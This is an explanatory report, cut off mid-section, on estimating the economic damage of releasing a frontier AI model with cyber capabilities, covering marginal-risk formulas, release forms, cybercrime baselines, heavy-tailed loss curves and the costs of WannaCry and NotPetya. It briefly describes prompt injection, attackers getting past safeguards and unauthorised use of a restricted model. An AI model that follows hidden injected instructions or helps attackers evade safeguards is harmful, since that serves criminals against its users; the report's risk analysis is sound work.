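# Estimating the economic damage a frontier AI model would cause if released

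## What an estimate of release damage has to measure

An estimate of release damage is a forecast, in money, of the extra harm people would do with an AI model if its developer released it. Such estimates matter most for frontier models, the most capable systems of their time, especially in computer security. Some models are good at finding vulnerabilities (flaws in software or hardware that an attacker could use) and at writing exploits (code that uses those flaws). These models help both the engineers who repair software and the criminals who break into it. The developer has to estimate the worldwide cost of releasing such a model before doing so.

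*Quick thoughts about Mythos* quotes Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who guessed that publishing Anthropic's Claude Mythos for anyone to download would cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Nobody can check a figure like this, or compare it with another, without knowing what alternative future it is measured against, how many years it covers and whose losses it includes.

### Two futures and a formula

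An estimate should measure marginal damage, which is the loss expected if the developer releases the model minus the baseline, the loss expected over the same period if it does not. Most of next year's cybercrime will happen either way, so the estimate should count only the difference the release makes. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argued for judging openly published models by this standard, comparing them with closed models or older technology such as web search. They reviewed seven kinds of misuse and found that, for most of them, past studies had not clearly assessed the marginal risk. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the six steps of their framework, in which analysts assess existing risks and existing defences before any evidence about the model. The baseline is itself a guess, since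 a rival may publish a similar model a few months later.

To turn the definition into arithmetic, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, split the yearly loss from any one type of attack into four factors: the number of attackers (N), the attacks each one makes in a year (A), the probability that an attack succeeds (P) and the loss from each success (L). Marginal damage is then the sum, over all types of attack, of

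(N × A × P × L, with the model) − (N × A × P × L, without it)

In the formula, uplift is the amount by which access to the model increases any of these factors. Companies' safety policies use the word more loosely. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, notes that several policies refer to "significant", "meaningful" or "material" uplift and that developers must use their own judgement about what these adjectives mean.

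Here is an example with invented numbers, for a single type of attack on small firms:

| Factor | Without the model | With the model | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 1,000 | 1,200 | 20% |
| Attacks per attacker per year | 20 | 25 | 25% |
| Probability of success | 5% | 6.5% | 30% |
| Loss per success | $100,000 | $100,000 | none |
| Expected loss per year | $100 million | $195 million | 95% |

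The marginal damage is $95 million a year. The yearly loss nearly doubled, even though no factor rose by more than 30%, because the increases multiply: 1.2 × 1.25 × 1.3 = 1.95. If the model also led attackers to target victims with 20% more to lose, the total yearly loss would reach $234 million.

Uplift does seem to spread across the factors in this way. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine types of attack and found that the AI systems of 2025 raised the expected loss in seven of them. All four factors contributed, and none dominated. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. Their baseline is a world where attackers get no useful help from AI, so their uplift is probably larger than what one more release would add when many capable models are already available.

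The formula is also easy to misapply, because P is an average over all attackers and a release can change who they are. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use a version that merges the first two factors into a single volume of attacks. For ransomware against large companies (attackers lock up a firm's data and demand payment), they assume a baseline of 50,000 attempts a year, half of them successful, with each success causing $4 million in damage, for a total of $100 billion. They then suppose that a highly capable model adds 10% more attempts and that these new attempts succeed 60% of the time, adding $12 billion in damage. This calculation leaves the original 50,000 attempts at their old success rate. If the established gangs used the model too and also reached 60%, total successes would rise from 25,000 to 33,000, and the same inputs would give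 a marginal damage of $32 billion, nearly three times as much.

### The form of release

Filling in the "with the model" half of the formula requires deciding what kind of release it describes. An open-weight release publishes the model's parameters, the learned numbers that make it work, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. Kapoor and colleagues point out that the developer cannot recall copies already made and by default does not see what people do with them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls such releases one-directional because a developer can publish a closed model's weights later but cannot undo the publication.

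A restricted release gives access only to vetted users, or only through a service that the developer controls. Anthropic first released Mythos this way in April 2026, in effect deciding who could use it (Fortune, 2026). *Who Pays?*, Surnow's analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, estimates that about fifty organisations had access for the first two months and about 200 after that. By June, a model of the same class was on general release, according to Nolan's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026). An estimate for a restricted release therefore applies only while the restriction lasts.

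Anterola and colleagues express the form of release as a multiplier on the damage, with ordinary public access through a service set at 1:

| Form of release | Low-skilled attackers | State-level attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Public service | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Public service with safety filters | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Vetted users only | 0.001 | 0.09 |
| Developer's own staff only | about 0 | about 0 |

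The authors assumed these values and say they have no source for them. The row for vetted users is still useful because it shows that restricting access changes the mix of attacks as well as their number. Identity checks keep out nearly all amateurs, but a state's hackers can pose as a legitimate customer. The flat 2.00 for open weights is harder to accept. Tse and colleagues observe that running and adapting the largest open models takes substantial computing power and expertise, which concentrates the danger among well-resourced groups. If so, amateurs should gain less from a download than professionals, at least until somebody hosts the model for them cheaply.

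An estimate also has to specify whether it measures the model with or without safeguards. Developers often test a model's cyber abilities before adding any safety measures, again afterwards, and once more close to release, according to the Frontier Model Forum, and the results can differ widely. For open weights, the test without safeguards is the relevant one, because users can train the refusals away. Murray and colleagues assume throughout their cyber models that attackers have complete access to the system's dangerous capabilities. For a guarded service, that assumption will overstate the damage unless attackers routinely get past the safeguards. An estimate for a restricted release still needs an allowance for leaks, since Surnow mentions reports of unauthorised use of Mythos during its most restricted phase. The multipliers of Anterola and colleagues include such an allowance.

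An estimate of release damage has to state the period it covers, because a total of ten billion dollars could accrue over a month or a decade. Published weights stay in circulation indefinitely, but the difference between the futures with and without the release shrinks as defenders repair the flaws the model can find and other developers release models just as good. Depending on how quickly both happen, the first year might include most of the damage or only a small part of it.

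Defenders will use the model too. In principle, the difference between two futures already includes their gains, but most estimates that use the formula count only the attackers' side. Anterola and colleagues set the defenders' gain to zero, then check how much this matters. If defensive use cancelled half of the added damage from the least sophisticated attacks, such as phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money) and off-the-shelf malware, their total would fall by more than a third. Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Global Cybercrime Damages*, even allow that AI's net effect on cybercrime could be beneficial.

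### Whose losses, and which ones

A single attack can produce several quite different bills. Lukosiute and colleagues sort them into four categories and include three in their own estimate of what cybercrime costs today:

| Category | What it covers | Included? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Money stolen, lost to fraud or paid as ransom | Yes |
| Response | Investigators, replacement equipment, legal fees, fines | Yes |
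| Defence | Staff and equipment for preventing attacks | Yes |
| Indirect | Interrupted business and public services, deaths, damaged reputation, stolen intellectual property | No |

They leave out the fourth category because methods for estimating it rely heavily on subjective judgement. That is reasonable for everyday fraud, where the stolen money is much of the harm, but it is a serious gap for attacks on hospitals or power grids, where interruption is the main harm and the ransom may be trivial by comparison. Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, paid a $4.4 million ransom in 2021. A count of direct losses would include only that payment and miss the halt in fuel deliveries.

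The estimate also depends on whether it counts losses to the victim or to society as a whole. Surnow lists what a data breach cost the credit-reporting firm Equifax: $221.5 million in the short term, $575–700 million in legal settlements and at least $1 billion in court-ordered security improvements. Equifax's total is therefore about $1.8 billion or more. The cost to society is different, because the settlements move money from the company to people whose data was stolen, and the new security may prevent later breaches. Adding those people's own losses to the settlements would count some of the harm twice. Theft also transfers money. When North Korean hackers took $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in 2025, they gained what the exchange lost. Estimates of cybercrime normally count the victim's full loss, a defensible convention that should be stated.

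Surnow expects the heaviest losses to fall on small firms and on firms outside the United States, because neither group is likely to get early access to the best defensive models. An estimate based on the accounts of large American companies would miss much of this damage.

Deaths are the hardest harm to express in dollars. Murray and colleagues measure all nine of their attack types in dollars, though they acknowledge that attacks on critical infrastructure could kill people. Deaths can be converted to dollars using the value of a statistical life, which government agencies use to weigh the cost of a safety rule against the deaths it would prevent. Anterola and colleagues mention this option for biological weapons but prefer to count casualties there directly, because people would dispute the conversion.

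### Averages and tails

The formula produces an expected loss, the average of all possible losses with each one weighted by its probability. Two models can have the same expected loss and pose very different dangers. With invented numbers again:

- Model A causes $1 billion of damage every year without fail. Expected loss: $1 billion. Chance of a year above $50 billion: zero.
- Model B has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage and otherwise causes none. Expected loss: $1 billion. Chance of a year above $50 billion: 1%.

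The last figure in each line is an exceedance probability, the chance that a year's losses go above a stated amount. It describes the tail of the distribution, meaning the rare and very large losses. A tail is heavy when these losses account for much of the average, as they do for Model B. The average is enough for weighing a release's total costs against its total benefits, but a government needs to look at the tail to judge whether its banks and hospitals could survive the worst year.

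In the cyber study by Murray and colleagues, the experts' answers about ransomware against small firms produced a distribution so skewed that fewer than a quarter of the simulated outcomes were at least as bad as the average. That spread comes from the experts' uncertainty about how much AI helps, and it captures little of the chance variation from one year to the next. A proper exceedance probability has to include both, because even someone who knew the uplift exactly could not predict which year a disaster would happen.

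The estimate also has to specify whether the threshold applies to a year's total or to a single incident. According to Lukosiute and colleagues, high estimates put the cost of WannaCry, a 2017 ransomware outbreak, at about $10 billion. Cybercrime as a whole costs hundreds of billions every year through many smaller crimes, and a release could add tens of billions to that total without any one major attack. Companies' safety policies have mostly focused on major attacks, and the Frontier Model Forum still lists as an open question how to weigh help for many novices against help for one group planning a large attack.

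To estimate these quantities, analysts can scale up today's cybercrime losses, fit curves to records of past incidents, follow vulnerabilities from discovery to exploitation, question experts, borrow insurers' catastrophe models or work out the cost of a disaster that has never happened. Scaling up losses is the quickest method because it needs only a baseline and a percentage.

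## Scaling up what cybercrime costs today

This method multiplies the yearly cost of cybercrime by the percentage increase the release would cause. If cybercrime costs $500 billion a year and a model would increase that by 2%, the marginal damage is $10 billion a year. That single percentage replaces all four factors of the formula for every type of attack.

Published figures for the baseline cost of cybercrime range from tens of billions of dollars a year to tens of trillions. In March 2026 Lukosiute and colleagues, who work with GovAI, a non-profit that studies how to govern AI, tried to find a figure that developers could use. They compared 27 estimates, 20 of which were their own rough extrapolations from other people's data. They counted fraud that relies on technology as well as attacks on computers, partly because criminals often use data stolen in a breach to defraud the people it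 describes.

### Why published totals disagree

The annual cost of cybercrime is the sum of the losses from each type of crime. The loss from each type is the number of possible victims, multiplied by the share who become victims in a year and by their average loss. Most methods get at least one of these three numbers wrong.

Some of the largest estimates of cybercrime's cost come from companies that sell security products and gain publicity from large numbers. One such company, eSentire, put the cost for 2024 at $9.5 trillion and published no method. Researchers who track payments into criminals' cryptocurrency wallets have better data, but nobody knows what share of criminal income passes through those wallets.

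Lukosiute and colleagues also tried to estimate the income of scam compounds, mostly in Southeast Asia, where gangs force trafficked people to defraud strangers online. Multiplying the number of workers by the monthly quotas that survivors describe gave $111–300 billion a year. Valuing each worker at the ransom that gangs demand for their release gave $0.7–35 billion.

The American research institute RAND produced some of the most quoted totals in 2018, using three models:

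- The first estimated how much companies could lose in intellectual property, assets and income, using an analysis of about 50 Dutch companies. The total was $799 billion.
- The second used the accounts of 4,447 listed companies and treated everything they owned as exposed to attack, even a cornfield. The total was $10.1 trillion.
- The third took about 900 recorded incidents, worked out what fraction of its revenue each victim had lost, and applied those fractions to whole industries. The total was $22.5 trillion, about 22% of world GDP.

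The first two models don't account for the probability that an attack happens. The third treats every company as if it had suffered an incident bad enough to enter a database. Lukosiute and colleagues conclude that RAND's figures describe the most that attackers could destroy, and note that RAND was not trying to measure actual yearly losses.

### Complaints to the FBI

Complaint data, by contrast, understate losses because most victims never complain. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) puts the losses that people and businesses reported to its Internet Crime Complaint Center at $20.9 billion in 2025, up 26% from $16.6 billion in 2024. Most of the victims are American, and the figures mainly cover money that went directly to criminals, some of which victims later recover.

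Lukosiute and colleagues scale the 2024 figure up to a world total using two assumptions. The first is that 10% of losses are reported to the FBI, based on a former head of the centre once saying that 10–12% of victims file complaints. The second is that cybercrime is proportional to GDP, and world GDP is 3.8 times that of the United States. The result is $16.6 billion × 10 × 3.8, or about $631 billion. If victims reported 90% of losses, the total would be $70 billion. The same calculation with the 2025 figure gives $793 billion at 10% reporting and $88 billion at 90%.

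The first correction assumes that unreported losses are as large, on average, as reported ones. That could be badly wrong. Suppose 1,000 people lose $500 each and ten people lose $100,000 each, for a true total of $1.5 million. If 5% of the first group and half of the second complain to the police, the reports cover 55 victims and $525,000 in losses. Those 55 are 5.4% of all victims, and dividing $525,000 by that share gives an estimate of about $9.6 million, more than six times the true total.

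American organisations that make this correction get very different answers. The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, multiplied the FBI's 2025 total by 7.1 in *The Scam Economy* to get $148.2 billion for the United States alone. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, told Congress in *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026) that consumers reported just over $12 billion of fraud in 2024 and that the true cost could be as high as $195.9 billion. It estimated that people aged 60 and over lost between $10.1 billion and $81.5 billion, according to FOX 13's *FTC finds spike in reported losses from fraud among seniors*. That is about 4 to 34 times the $2.4 billion they reported.

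The mix of crimes matters as much as the total. Fraud makes up 85% of the losses reported to the FBI, and investment scams alone account for $8.6 billion. Ransomware accounts for $32 million, less than 0.2% of the total. The FBI says this figure normally leaves out lost business, staff time and repairs, and that some victims report no amount. Scaling it up with the same two corrections gives about $1.2 billion worldwide. In the calculation described earlier, Anterola and colleagues assumed $100 billion for ransomware against large companies alone.

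### Building a total from surveys

Surveys avoid the reporting problem by asking a random sample of people or businesses whether they were victims. Lukosiute and colleagues therefore built their own estimate from two surveys and added what the world spends on security.

The estimate for businesses uses the UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025* (2025), which sampled firms at random, including the smallest. The table shows the calculation step by step, with each result carried into the next row.

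| Step | Value | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses that had a breach or attack in the past year | 43% | |
| Share of those that suffered actual harm | 16% | |
| Average cost of the worst incident, if harmed | £8,260 | $726 per business |
| Allowance for all other incidents | × 3 | $2,180 per business |
| British businesses with employees | 1.43 million | $3.1 billion |
| Allowance for the public sector | × 1.8 | $5.6 billion |
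| From Britain to the world, by GDP | × 32 | $179 billion |

The paper rounds this to $200 billion. The first three rows come from the survey, but the multipliers of 3, 1.8 and 32 are the paper's own assumptions. The 3 is there because the survey recorded costs only for each firm's most disruptive incident. The paper estimates that the average affected firm faced about 20 attacks a year. If only the worst attack cost anything, the world total would be $60 billion, and if all 20 cost the same, it would be $1.2 trillion. The paper uses 3 because the worst incident probably accounts for much of a firm's yearly loss.

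The 1.8 multiplier comes from government spending, which is about 44% of British GDP. Much of that spending is pensions and benefits, which hackers cannot disrupt the way they disrupt a hospital, so the multiplier may be too high.

The £8,260 average is less reliable than it looks. Fewer than 80 firms with 250 or more employees gave cost figures, and that size class includes employers with more than 100,000 staff. The average could depend on whether the sample includes one such employer that had a very bad year. The next edition, the UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), dropped average costs because a few large answers made them unreliable. It gives the median instead, which was £560 among firms that suffered harm. One in twenty of those firms lost £15,000 or more.

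The calculation needs the average rather than the median, because a total has to include the expensive cases. Using the median of £560 would give a world total of only $12 billion. Computer Weekly (2026) mentions separate British government research that put the average cost of an incident at £195,000, presumably for much more serious incidents. Using that figure would give a world total above $4 trillion.

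For individuals, the authors used a survey of about 10,000 American adults that Breen, Herley and Redmiles ran in 2020. It covered six crimes, including card fraud, extortion and goods that never arrived. Multiplying the share of people who suffered each crime by the average loss, and adding the results, gives $49 per adult per year. The rest of the calculation is:

$49 × 1.25 (inflation) ÷ 0.30 (share of individual cybercrime covered) × 267 million adults × 3.8 (world GDP over US GDP) = $207 billion

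The study rounds the $240 billion in its table down to $200 billion. The 0.30 is the most doubtful number in the calculation. The six crimes made up 30% of individuals' complaints to the FBI in 2019 but only 14% in 2024, as other kinds of fraud grew. The table lists 14%, but the calculation beneath it divides by 30%. Dividing by 14% would give $444 billion and raise the study's overall total from $500 billion to almost $750 billion.

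Most of this result also comes from a small number of respondents. Bank and card fraud contributes $38 of the $49, and only 1.1% of the sample, roughly 110 people, had lost money to it. One more respondent who lost $100,000 would raise the average by $10 per adult and the world total by about $42 billion. Losses of this size are becoming more common. The FTC attributes the growth in reported fraud largely to people who lost $100,000 or more.

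The last component is spending on defence. Three market research firms put worldwide security spending in 2024 at $155 billion, $193 billion and $244 billion. Lukosiute and colleagues took $200 billion as a rough midpoint. Part of that money pays for cleaning up after attacks, which the business estimate already includes, so they assumed that part was half and counted the remaining $100 billion.

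Both world totals come from scaling up a survey estimate by GDP, which multiplies one estimate by 32. This assumes that criminals take the same share of every economy, which may not be true. The security company Kaspersky finds ransomware less common in and around Russia, probably because many of the gangs operate from there. If the rest of the world lost half as much per dollar of GDP as Britain and the United States, the sum of the two world totals would fall from $386 billion to about $224 billion.

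The study's final estimate is about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The interval reflects the researchers' judgement of how wrong the estimate could be and is not calculated from the inputs. Newer American figures suggest that the true cost lies in the upper half of that interval. The study's method implies that individuals in the United States lose about $55 billion a year. The FTC's highest estimate is more than three times that, although it includes offline fraud.

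### From a percentage to dollars

A baseline makes it easy to calculate how much uplift would cause a given amount of damage. Companies and lawmakers have used some of the amounts below as damage thresholds, the levels of harm at which a policy or law calls for extra safeguards.

| Added damage per year | Baseline $100 billion | Baseline $500 billion | Baseline $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
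| $10 billion | 10% | 2% | 1% |
| $100 billion | 100% | 20% | 10% |

Lukosiute and colleagues stress the middle column. They call a 20% increase relatively modest and think criminals could reach it by doing what they already do more efficiently. The outer columns make that conclusion less secure. To add $100 billion, a model would have to double all cybercrime at the low end of the interval, but increase it by only 10% at the high end. A 20% increase could add anywhere from $20 billion to $200 billion.

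Applying the percentage to the full $500 billion also assumes that security spending rises by the same percentage as crime. It might, but companies set their budgets in advance and could take years to adjust. If spending stayed the same, a 20% rise in the other $400 billion would add $80 billion, and reaching $100 billion would take a 25% rise.

The top row of the table is more robust. Even with the smallest baseline, a 1% increase in cybercrime costs $1 billion a year. A developer who argues that a release will do less damage than that has to show that the release's effect on crime is tiny, or that defenders will gain at least as much.

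### What a percentage leaves out

The method doesn't include an estimate of uplift, the number that matters most, which Lukosiute and colleagues leave to future research. The closest official statistic comes from the FBI, which labeled 22,364 complaints in 2025 as related to AI, with losses of $893 million, or 4% of the total. This is a poor measure of uplift because some of those victims would have lost their money to an ordinary scam anyway, and other victims will not have noticed that AI was involved.

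A single percentage also hides which crimes the model would affect. The main concern about frontier models is hacking, but most of the baseline is fraud, much of which needs no hacking. The FBI groups data breaches, ransomware, malware, SIM swapping (hijacking a victim's phone number) and botnets (networks of hijacked computers) as cyber threats. Together they account for $518 million of reported losses, 2.5% of the total. If a model affected only these crimes, losses from them would have to rise to nine times their current level to raise the total by 20%. The true share is certainly higher, because the FBI's figures miss much of the cost of ransomware and because much fraud begins with stolen data. Still, an analyst would do better to choose a separate uplift for each type of crime than to apply one percentage to all of them.

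New crimes are harder to estimate because their baseline is zero, and any percentage of zero is zero. Lukosiute and colleagues cite prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document for somebody else's AI system to follow. Nobody could have estimated losses from this by scaling up crime figures from 2020. Scaling up past figures also fails if a model makes a rare and difficult kind of attack cheap enough for ordinary criminals.

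Besides indirect costs, the baseline leaves out undetected attacks, because survey respondents can't report breaches they don't know about. The Chinese state hackers known as Volt Typhoon kept access to some American networks for at least five years before anyone discovered them. A model that mostly helped spies or people attacking hospitals could do great harm with little effect on this baseline.

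No one could check the forecast afterwards by watching the totals, either. Losses reported to the FBI have grown by more than 20% in every year since 2020, so a further 20% from one model would be hard to distinguish from the trend. Some of that growth may be better reporting, since complaints rose by 17% in 2025. Surveys are too noisy to show whether a model had raised losses. Between the last two editions of the British survey, the share of breached businesses that suffered harm rose from 16% to 19%. The UK government describes this as consistent with the year before, yet using 19% in the business calculation raises the world total by $34 billion.

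Lukosiute and colleagues propose watching for more specific signs instead, such as AI-written code in malware, discussion of AI tools on criminal forums and changes in the number of people working for scam operations. A standing panel of experts would then judge from these signs whether losses from a given type of crime had risen by, say, 20%. The panel's judgment might be well informed, but it would be an opinion rather than a measurement.

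Rare disasters are the largest gap in this estimate. A survey of about 2,000 British firms in an ordinary year is unlikely to capture an outbreak on the scale of WannaCry, and multiplying its results by 1.2 does not make up for the omission. Estimating losses from such outbreaks requires records of individual incidents over many years.

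## Incident records and the size of rare large losses

Analysts use records of individual incidents to estimate how often losses of each size occur, then extrapolate to losses larger than any on record. Two defensible extrapolations can differ by a factor of ten or more.

### How incidents get into the records

The leading commercial collection comes from Advisen, an insurance data company now owned by Zywave. Its staff gather incidents from news reports, regulators, other data vendors and the breach notices that American states publish. *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* (Shevchenko, Jang and colleagues, 2022) analysed the 132,126 incidents Advisen listed for 2008 to 2020. About 83% took place in the United States and under 3% in the European Union. Only 4,667 of the incidents, or 3.5%, had a loss figure.

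Companies dislike admitting to an attack, so much of what the collection contains depends on disclosure law. American firms have 60 days to tell the people affected by a data breach, while firms elsewhere often have no such deadline. Late reports can also make cyber risk appear to be falling to anyone who fits a trend to the last few years of data. The yearly count rose from 4,800 incidents in 2008 to 16,800 in 2016 and then fell in all the most affected sectors at once. Shevchenko and colleagues attribute the fall to reports that had not yet arrived.

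Many of the losses did not come from hacking. The largest group, 1,916 of the 4,667, comes from the unauthorised use of personal information to contact people or publicise facts about them. Extortion, which includes ransomware, accounts for 137 losses, and attacks on industrial control systems account for six. The records therefore contain few cases of some of the attacks that worry AI developers most.

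Other collections have different gaps:

| Records | How incidents enter | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Advisen | News, regulators, breach notices, data vendors | Few loss figures, mostly American |
| Privacy Rights Clearinghouse | Publicly reported American data breaches | Number of people's records exposed, but no dollar losses |
| Operational-risk databases such as ORX | Banks pool reports of their own losses | Banks only |
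| Insurance claims | Policyholders ask for payment | Payouts omit losses below the deductible or above the policy limit |

Shevchenko and colleagues found no clear relationship between the number of records exposed in an incident and the dollar loss, so estimating losses from record counts is unreliable. The Cyentia Institute, a research firm that studies incident losses, has drawn on Advisen's data, so agreement between their figures is weak evidence that either is right.

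### Simulating a year of losses

Malavasi, Peters and colleagues (2021), in *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability*, describe the standard method, which banks already use for fraud, system failures and similar losses. It has four steps:

1. Fit a distribution to the number of incidents per year. The usual choice is the Poisson distribution, which describes independent events that happen at a steady average rate. If the counts vary more than that from year to year, analysts use the negative binomial distribution, which allows for the extra variation.
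2. Fit a distribution to the size of the losses. Analysts often fit a separate curve above a high threshold, so that thousands of small losses do not determine the shape of the tail.
3. Draw a number of incidents at random, draw a size for each one and add them up. The sum is one simulated year.
4. Repeat this 100,000 times. The average of the yearly totals is the expected loss, and the amount that only 500 of the simulated years exceed is the one-in-200-year loss.

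To estimate marginal damage, an analyst would run the simulation twice, with and without the uplift from the model.

The method normally assumes that incidents are independent, but a single worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer, can cause many incidents at once. The WannaCry worm infected about 230,000 computers within hours. If a database lists each victim separately, the simulation treats the infections as unrelated and will almost never put so many in the same week. Analysts who want to model outbreaks therefore have to group the victims by cause.

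### Two curves that agree on ordinary losses

The size distribution usually has one of two shapes. In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve, so each further tenfold increase in size cuts the probability by a larger factor than the one before. In a Pareto tail, every tenfold increase cuts it by the same factor:

P(loss > x) = C × x^(−α)

Here C is a constant and α is the tail index. A lower index means a heavier tail. A loss ten times as large is a tenth as likely when α = 1 and a quarter as likely when α = 0.6.

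Shevchenko and colleagues fitted a lognormal curve to the Advisen losses, with a median of $108,000. On that curve, one loss in ten exceeds $6.4 million and one in twenty exceeds $20 million. A Pareto tail with α = 0.6 passes through the same two points, but the curves separate quickly after that:

| Share of losses that are larger | Lognormal | Pareto tail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | $6.4 million | $6.4 million |
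| 1 in 20 | $20 million | $20 million |
| 1 in 100 | $176 million | $294 million |
| 1 in 2,000 | $3.8 billion | $43 billion |

If an industry suffers ten such losses a year, it suffers 2,000 in 200 years, so its one-in-200-year loss is roughly the amount in the bottom row. That amount is $3.8 billion on one curve and $43 billion on the other. Data on losses between $6 million and $20 million would not be enough to choose between the curves.

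The choice of curve affects the estimated loss more than a moderate uplift does. If a release raised the number of incidents by 20%, the one-in-200-year loss would rise from $3.8 billion to $4.4 billion on the lognormal curve, and from $43 billion to $58 billion on the Pareto curve.

The lognormal fits Advisen's largest losses better than the Pareto curve does. Of 4,667 losses, about eight exceeded $1 billion, whereas the lognormal predicts about ten and the Pareto about 22. The Pareto curve also gives absurd results if it has no upper limit. Applied to the whole collection, at about 360 losses a year, it puts the one-in-200-year loss at $17 trillion, far more than any company is worth. The lognormal puts it at $66 billion, which is also well beyond anything in the data.

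### Whether the average is infinite

If the tail index is 1 or lower, the distribution has an infinite mean. Any recorded set of losses still has a finite average, but that average does not converge as records accumulate, because occasionally a new loss is larger than most of the earlier ones combined.

Published estimates differ on whether the mean loss per incident is finite. Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, found an infinite mean for the number of identities lost, and Malavasi and colleagues found one for dollar losses. *Incident-Specific Cyber Insurance* (2023) found that a lognormal distribution, whose mean is always finite, fitted each type of incident best. Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz (2022), in *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk*, also found a finite mean, using complaints to the French Gendarmerie, a national police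 force.

| Study | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Maillart and Sornette | 956 American incidents, 2000–2008 | Tail index 0.7 ± 0.1 |
| Malavasi and colleagues | 3,792 Advisen losses, 2008–2020 | Tail index below 0.5 |
| *Incident-Specific Cyber Insurance* | 3,978 incidents with known losses | Lognormal |
| Dacorogna and colleagues | Complaints to the Gendarmerie | Finite mean |

The sample size for Maillart and Sornette comes from a later review, *Aggregate Cyber-Risk Management in the IoT Age* (2021), which also reports that Edwards and colleagues fitted data breach sizes with a lognormal distribution or a skewed version of it.

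The index below 0.5 is probably too low for the largest losses. Malavasi and colleagues calculated it at many cut-offs, each time using only the losses above the cut-off. Low cut-offs include ordinary losses, which can lower the index. The lognormal curve in the example above has a finite mean, yet the same calculation with the cut-off at its median would give an index of about 0.4. Shevchenko and colleagues report that 1.4% of Advisen losses exceed $100 million and 0.17% exceed $1 billion, which implies an index of about 0.9 between those amounts. Only eight losses exceed $1 billion, so the true value could easily be above or below 1.

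An infinite mean would make the definition of marginal damage useless, since it would require subtracting one infinite expected loss from another. The world has a finite amount to lose, so an analyst can cap the distribution, but the expected loss then depends heavily on the cap. With a tail index of 0.6, raising the cap tenfold multiplies the expected loss by about 2.5. Exceedance probabilities avoid this problem, because the chance that annual losses will exceed $50 billion does not depend on whether the worst possible year costs $1 trillion or $10 trillion.

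These estimates mostly concern losses at single organisations. In *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) studied events with several victims. They used a language model to group insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 by cause and found more than 150 such events. Since payouts are a poor guide to total losses, they measured each event's size by the number of policyholders who claimed, adjusted for the number of claims in each year's data.

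The sizes of these events plausibly followed a Pareto tail. Events ten times larger were five to seven times rarer, which corresponds to a tail index between 0.7 and 0.85. On that basis, Henderson and colleagues expect an event 100 times the size of the largest in their data, costing $100–250 billion, about once every 206 years.

That forecast extrapolates from five years of claims to two centuries and assumes that losses grow in proportion to the number of victims. The data also mix attacks with accidents. A faulty software update caused one of the three largest events, the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, so an AI model that helps attackers would not have made it more likely.

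### What WannaCry and NotPetya cost

Even the best-known losses are uncertain. WannaCry spread in May 2017. On 27 June, Russian military intelligence released NotPetya against Ukraine, and it reached multinational companies through their Ukrainian offices. Halstead and Righetti (2026) tried to trace the popular damage estimates for both attacks in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a GovAI report. The estimates of $4 billion and $8 billion for WannaCry both lead back to Cyence, a cyber insurance company, but Halstead and Righetti could find neither the original source nor the calculation. The usual $10 billion estimate for NotPetya comes from Tom Bossert, the White House homeland security adviser at the time, and no calculation for it is public.

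*Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020), a careful study of the NotPetya worm, uses company filings and news reports to identify eight listed companies that the worm hit directly and that had identifiable trading partners. The eight companies' reported costs total $1.8 billion, including $670 million at the drug maker Merck, $400 million at FedEx and $300 million at the shipping company Maersk.

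The study also estimated losses along supply chains by comparing 233 customers of the eight companies with similar firms that did not buy from them, before and after the attack. The customers' yearly profits fell by 1.3% of their assets relative to the comparison group, or about $7.3 billion in total by a conservative estimate. Customers with one to four suppliers in the affected supplier's industry lost the most, and those with five or more had no measurable loss. Suppliers to the eight companies lost no measurable profit either. Counting only direct losses would have missed four-fifths of the $9.1 billion total.

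Halstead and Righetti point out that this total could be too high or too low. Some of the lost profit went to competitors, so society did not lose it, and some sales were only delayed. The skincare company Beiersdorf, for example, moved €35 million of sales into the next quarter. But the study also leaves out governments, unlisted companies and every firm in Ukraine, where about 75% of the infections occurred. Adjusting for Ukraine raises the total to about $17 billion. A different method, which starts from the Ukrainian finance minister's claim that NotPetya cost 0.5% of the country's GDP, gives only $2.6 billion worldwide. Halstead and Righetti settle on roughly $10 billion, which matches Bossert's figure but is supported by a calculation.

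Halstead and Righetti estimate the damage from WannaCry at roughly $1 billion, with much less confidence. They get an upper bound of about $4 billion by assuming that each infection cost as much as a NotPetya infection, although WannaCry did less damage to the computers it reached. They base the $1 billion estimate on a study that put the cost to English hospitals at £6 million. Scaling this up to the world depends on subjective assumptions. Their best guess gives $1 billion, but assuming that the world economy lost the same share as the health service gives more than $4 billion from almost the same starting figure.

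### How close they came to $100 billion

Both worms did far less damage than they could have. WannaCry had a kill switch that stopped it from encrypting files once somebody registered a certain web address, and a security researcher registered it about seven hours into the attack. NotPetya's designers aimed it mainly at Ukraine. Microsoft had also released a patch for the underlying vulnerability at least a month before each attack, so many computers were already protected.

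Halstead and Righetti estimate what versions without these limits would have cost in 2017:

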